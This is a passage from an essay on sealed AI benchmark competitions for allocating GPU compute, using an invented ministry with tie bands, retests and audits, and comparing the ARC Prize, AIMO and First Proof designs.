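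Writing unrelated items would help, because the 4,000 grouped items give only about as much information as 2,100 unrelated ones. The ministry should therefore be willing to pay almost twice as much for an unrelated item. It can also have each model answer every item several times and average the results. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score. The repeated answers still count as a single test if the ministry fixes their number in advance and no team can pick its best answer.

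The 10% disagreement rate is only a planning assumption. Models trained from scratch may disagree on 20% of items, which would raise the standard error for unrelated items to 0.7 points. The ministry should therefore publish the formula for the tie band before the test, then calculate the band from the results.

### The order of events

1. **Publish the rule.** It includes the weights, the tie-band formula, the pass marks for the gates and the penalties. It also lists the other weights that the ministry will try, from 40–60 to 60–40, so that officials can't look for weights that favour a particular team.
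2. **Freeze and register the entries.** Each team names one final model, gives the custodian a copy and lists its data suppliers.
3. **Run the sealed test once.** The custodian tests all six models in the same week on its own machines.
4. **Try the other weights.** If a team's award depends on which weights the ministry uses, that team enters the draw.
5. **Allocate.** Winners can start work immediately but receive only 10,000 GPU-hours until the audit is complete.
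6. **Audit.** The custodian retests every model on 2,000 held-back items, which different staff have kept separately. A team that falls by at least 3.5 points more than the others' average has to open its training records.
7. **Publish all the scores.** The ministry releases them for both tests, including which items each model got right, so that outsiders can repeat the calculations.

The audit comes after the allocation because examining training records could take weeks, and the GPUs would otherwise sit idle. The small first instalment limits how much the ministry can lose.

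The ministry decides who enters the draw by comparing each team with those on either side of the cutoff. With three awards, a team wins outright if it beats the fourth-placed team by more than the tie band, and loses outright if it trails the third-placed team by more than the band. Everyone else enters the draw for the remaining places. This avoids a common problem with ties, in which team A is tied with team B and B with team C, but A is clearly ahead of C.

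### Who receives what

The table gives the results of round one. The total is the average of the first two scores.

| Team | Reasoning and coding | National language | Total | Retest | Final award, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 76.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 120,000 |
| Elm | 74.0 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 64.0 | 10,000, then withdrawn |
| Birch | 69.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 0 |
| Cedar | 66.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 120,000 |
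| Fir | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 120,000 |
| Oak | 63.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 0 |

Ash and Elm beat fourth-placed Cedar by more than 2 points, so both win outright. Oak trails third-placed Birch by 5 points and is out. Birch, Cedar and Fir are within half a point of one another and enter a draw for the remaining place. The custodian draws all three names, in case another place opens up, and the order is Cedar, Fir, Birch.

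The other weights don't change who wins outright or who enters the draw, but they change the order of the tied teams. Birch leads the three with 67.4 when 60% of the weight is on reasoning and coding, but is last with 66.6, just behind Fir and Cedar, when 40% is.

Elm's score falls by 6.5 points on the retest, while the others fall by 0.5 on average. The difference of 6 points is about five times its standard error. According to its training records, Elm bought data containing about 720 of the 4,000 test items from a supplier that had hired one of the item writers. A model that can answer 64% of new items and has the answers to 18% of the test would score 64 + 0.18 × 36, or 70.5%, which matches Elm's original score.

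Elm may not have known, but the ministry withdraws the award anyway because Elm's real ability wouldn't have earned it. The ministry bars Elm from round two only if Elm concealed the supplier. Without Elm, the same three teams are tied for two places, so Fir takes the second. The ministry uses its reserve to replace the 10,000 hours that Elm has already used.

Birch has grounds for complaint, since it scored higher than both of the teams that beat it in the draw. If the ministry knew nothing else about the teams, Birch's half-point lead over Fir would mean about a 77% chance that Birch is the better team, and a draw ignores that. The ministry could use a narrower band, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does, and accept more false separations. But with a lead this small, choosing the wrong team would do little harm, and Birch's lead depends on the weights. If 80,000 hours were enough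 for a useful training run, splitting the 240,000 hours three ways would be fairer than drawing lots.

Round two has two awards and uses new items and the same rule. Ash scores 79.0, Cedar 74.5, Fir 71.5, Birch 68.0 and Oak 63.0. Cedar beats Fir by 3 points, which is more than the tie band, so the ministry gives the awards to Ash and Cedar without a draw. Over the two rounds, Ash and Cedar receive 420,000 hours each, Fir 120,000 and Elm 10,000, which leaves 30,000 for testing.

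Cedar's later award partly reflects its luck in round one. Cedar improved by 7.7 points and Fir by 5.0, while unfunded Birch improved by 1.0. Three teams are too few to establish how much of the improvement came from the compute.

### What the ARC Prize does differently

The ARC Prize is an annual Kaggle competition for systems that solve puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unstated rule, and the system has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI-2 test, which has 120 "semi-private" tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and another 120 private tasks for the final ranking. The semi-private tasks may have leaked, because the organisers have also used them to test commercial models on the developers' servers.

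ARC Prize entrants run their systems on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that the limit for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 was four L4 GPUs for 12 hours. Entrants must also publish their code before they learn their official private scores. This timing matters because a team that knew it had lost would have little reason to publish. The invented ministry requires less disclosure because commercial developers might refuse to give away their models, but this means outsiders can't inspect the winning systems.

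The competition also pays teams to share their work early. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* set aside $75,000 for the best systems that entrants published by two deadlines during the contest. One of the June winners said that checks on the public games weren't a reliable guide to leaderboard scores (ARC Prize, 2026). The ministry's practice tests should therefore come from the same item-writing process as the real test.

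*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that no team reached the 85% target in the 2024 or 2025 competition. Faisal reported that four teams reached it in 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. With only 120 tasks, luck can decide who passes such a target. A system that can solve 82% of similar tasks would have about a 20% chance of scoring at least 85%. If two systems had different results on 10% of tasks, with one solving a task that the other failed, their scores would have to differ by almost 6 points before the organisers could tell which was better, even without correcting for the many pairs being compared.

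The organisers made the 2026 rewards less dependent on rank. An early version of ARC Prize's rules offered $425,000 for first place on ARC-AGI-2 and $50,000 for second. The later version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, offered $75,000 and $50,000, plus a $275,000 grand prize that judges award for the best written account of a solution. This cut the gap between the first and second place prizes from $375,000 to $25,000. Chen also won the grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

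The rules also set a $150,000 bonus for the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but Faisal reported that all four teams shared it. ARC Prize reserves the right to make more or fewer awards than it has announced. That is reasonable for a private foundation, but a ministry allocating public compute would face appeals if it changed an award after seeing the scores.

The main lesson from 2025 comes from Chollet and colleagues, who argue that developers can overfit even to a private test if it closely resembles the public tasks. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the standard ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its training evidently included a lot of ARC data, but they couldn't measure how much this had helped.

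The ministry's retest has the same weakness, since targeted training would raise scores on both sets of items. The custodian could add a few hundred items of an unfamiliar kind to the retest and publish the results separately. A low score on these items might reflect a difference in skills rather than overfitting, so the ministry shouldn't use it to withdraw an award.

### What the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize does differently

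The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, rewards open systems that solve olympiad-style mathematics problems. In the first contest, the private leaderboard determined how the top five teams shared $253,952, according to XTX Markets. The rest of the $1.048 million pool was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public and the private leaderboard. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters.

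The third contest, which ended in 2026, offered $270,000 for first place and almost $1.6 million for reaching 47 out of 50, according to the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues reported in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) that the contest drew more than 4,000 teams.

Nitarach, an entrant in that contest, measured how much luck affects a single run by submitting the same system 21 times (*Model Capability Dominates*, 2026). It solved between 34 and 42 of the 50 problems, with an average of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. A new prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, which looked like an improvement, but the next two runs scored 38 and 34. Nitarach put the chance of any one run reaching a score of 42 at 5.6%. Nitarach made 42 submissions in total, which at that rate gives about a 91% chance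 of seeing such a score at least once.

This kind of luck matters a lot when 47 correct answers are worth $1.6 million. A system that solves 45 problems on average, with the same standard deviation, has about a 19% chance of reaching 47 in a single run. With dozens of submissions, it would almost certainly reach 47 on the public leaderboard at least once, so requiring that score there adds little protection. If the private score came from one run, the system would still have about a 19% chance of winning.

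If the organisers averaged eight private runs instead, that chance would fall below 1%. Each run may take up to five hours on one H100 GPU, so eight runs would use at most 40 GPU-hours per finalist. Averaging would remove most of the effect of random variation between runs, but not the effect of which 50 problems are on the test.

Related items are a bigger problem in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a separate contest that uses AIMO problems and models. Entrants identify which models would still solve a problem if its details changed. Štefánik and colleagues planned a test with 30 secret problems and at least eight models, which they counted as 240 test cases. But the eight cases for each problem are related, and if their correlation were 0.3, the 240 cases would provide about as much information as 77 unrelated ones.

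The organisers planned to limit submissions, run entries offline and compare the finalists with paired tests. But they also planned a leaderboard showing results on the private test set in real time, which would let entrants tune their entries to that very small set. The invented ministry withholds its sealed scores until all entries are final. The challenge is safer than the ministry's plan in one respect, because entrants apply for computing time instead of winning it by rank.

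### What the plan costs

The ministry needs 6,000 items per round, or 12,000 in all. At an assumed $40 each, they would cost $480,000. A million GPU-hours at $2.50 each would be worth $2.5 million, so writing the test would cost almost a fifth as much as the compute it allocates.

Harder questions cost more to mark as well as to write. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, gives each system a single attempt at each problem. It brought together thirty expert reviewers in October 2026 to mark five systems' answers to ten problems (First Proof, 2026). The systems cost between $36 and about $2,000 to run. The ministry can't afford to have experts mark 4,000 items, so it has to choose questions that a program can mark, which leaves out much of what its users may want.

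Teams also get less feedback. With two practice tests in six months, a team may spend months on an approach that doesn't work. The ministry could add practice tests, but each would need new items.

Everyone has to trust the custodian, which holds the answers, copies of unreleased models and the results of the draw. Storing the two sets of items separately helped the ministry catch Elm, but if the item writer had worked on both sets, Elm's score would have stayed high on the retest. Observers from the teams can watch the draw and check the machines, though they can't check the questions without seeing them.

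Keeping the items secret also prevents independent researchers from looking for faulty questions or testing other models. Publishing the items afterwards solves part of this problem. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) includes the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. The ministry could do the same after each round, but it would then need an entirely new test for the next round.

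### What a small organiser should keep

A university with 20,000 GPU-hours to give away, worth $50,000 at the same price, can't afford this plan. It can still, at little cost, publish its rule in advance, accept one final model per team and test each model once on questions that no team has seen. A colleague at another university can hold the questions, and the organiser can reserve a quarter of them to retest the winners.

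The competition can do without a public leaderboard, and it doesn't need to try other weights if there is only one score, but it should keep the tie band. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions. If those questions are unrelated and disagreement is 10%, the band for six teams is about 3 points. But at $40 each, the questions would cost $40,000, almost as much as the compute.

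With 300 questions, the cost falls to $12,000 and the tie band widens to more than 5 points, which might cover most of the teams. The organiser would then do better to use the test as pass/fail and divide the hours equally among the teams that pass, or draw lots among them if equal shares would be too small to use.
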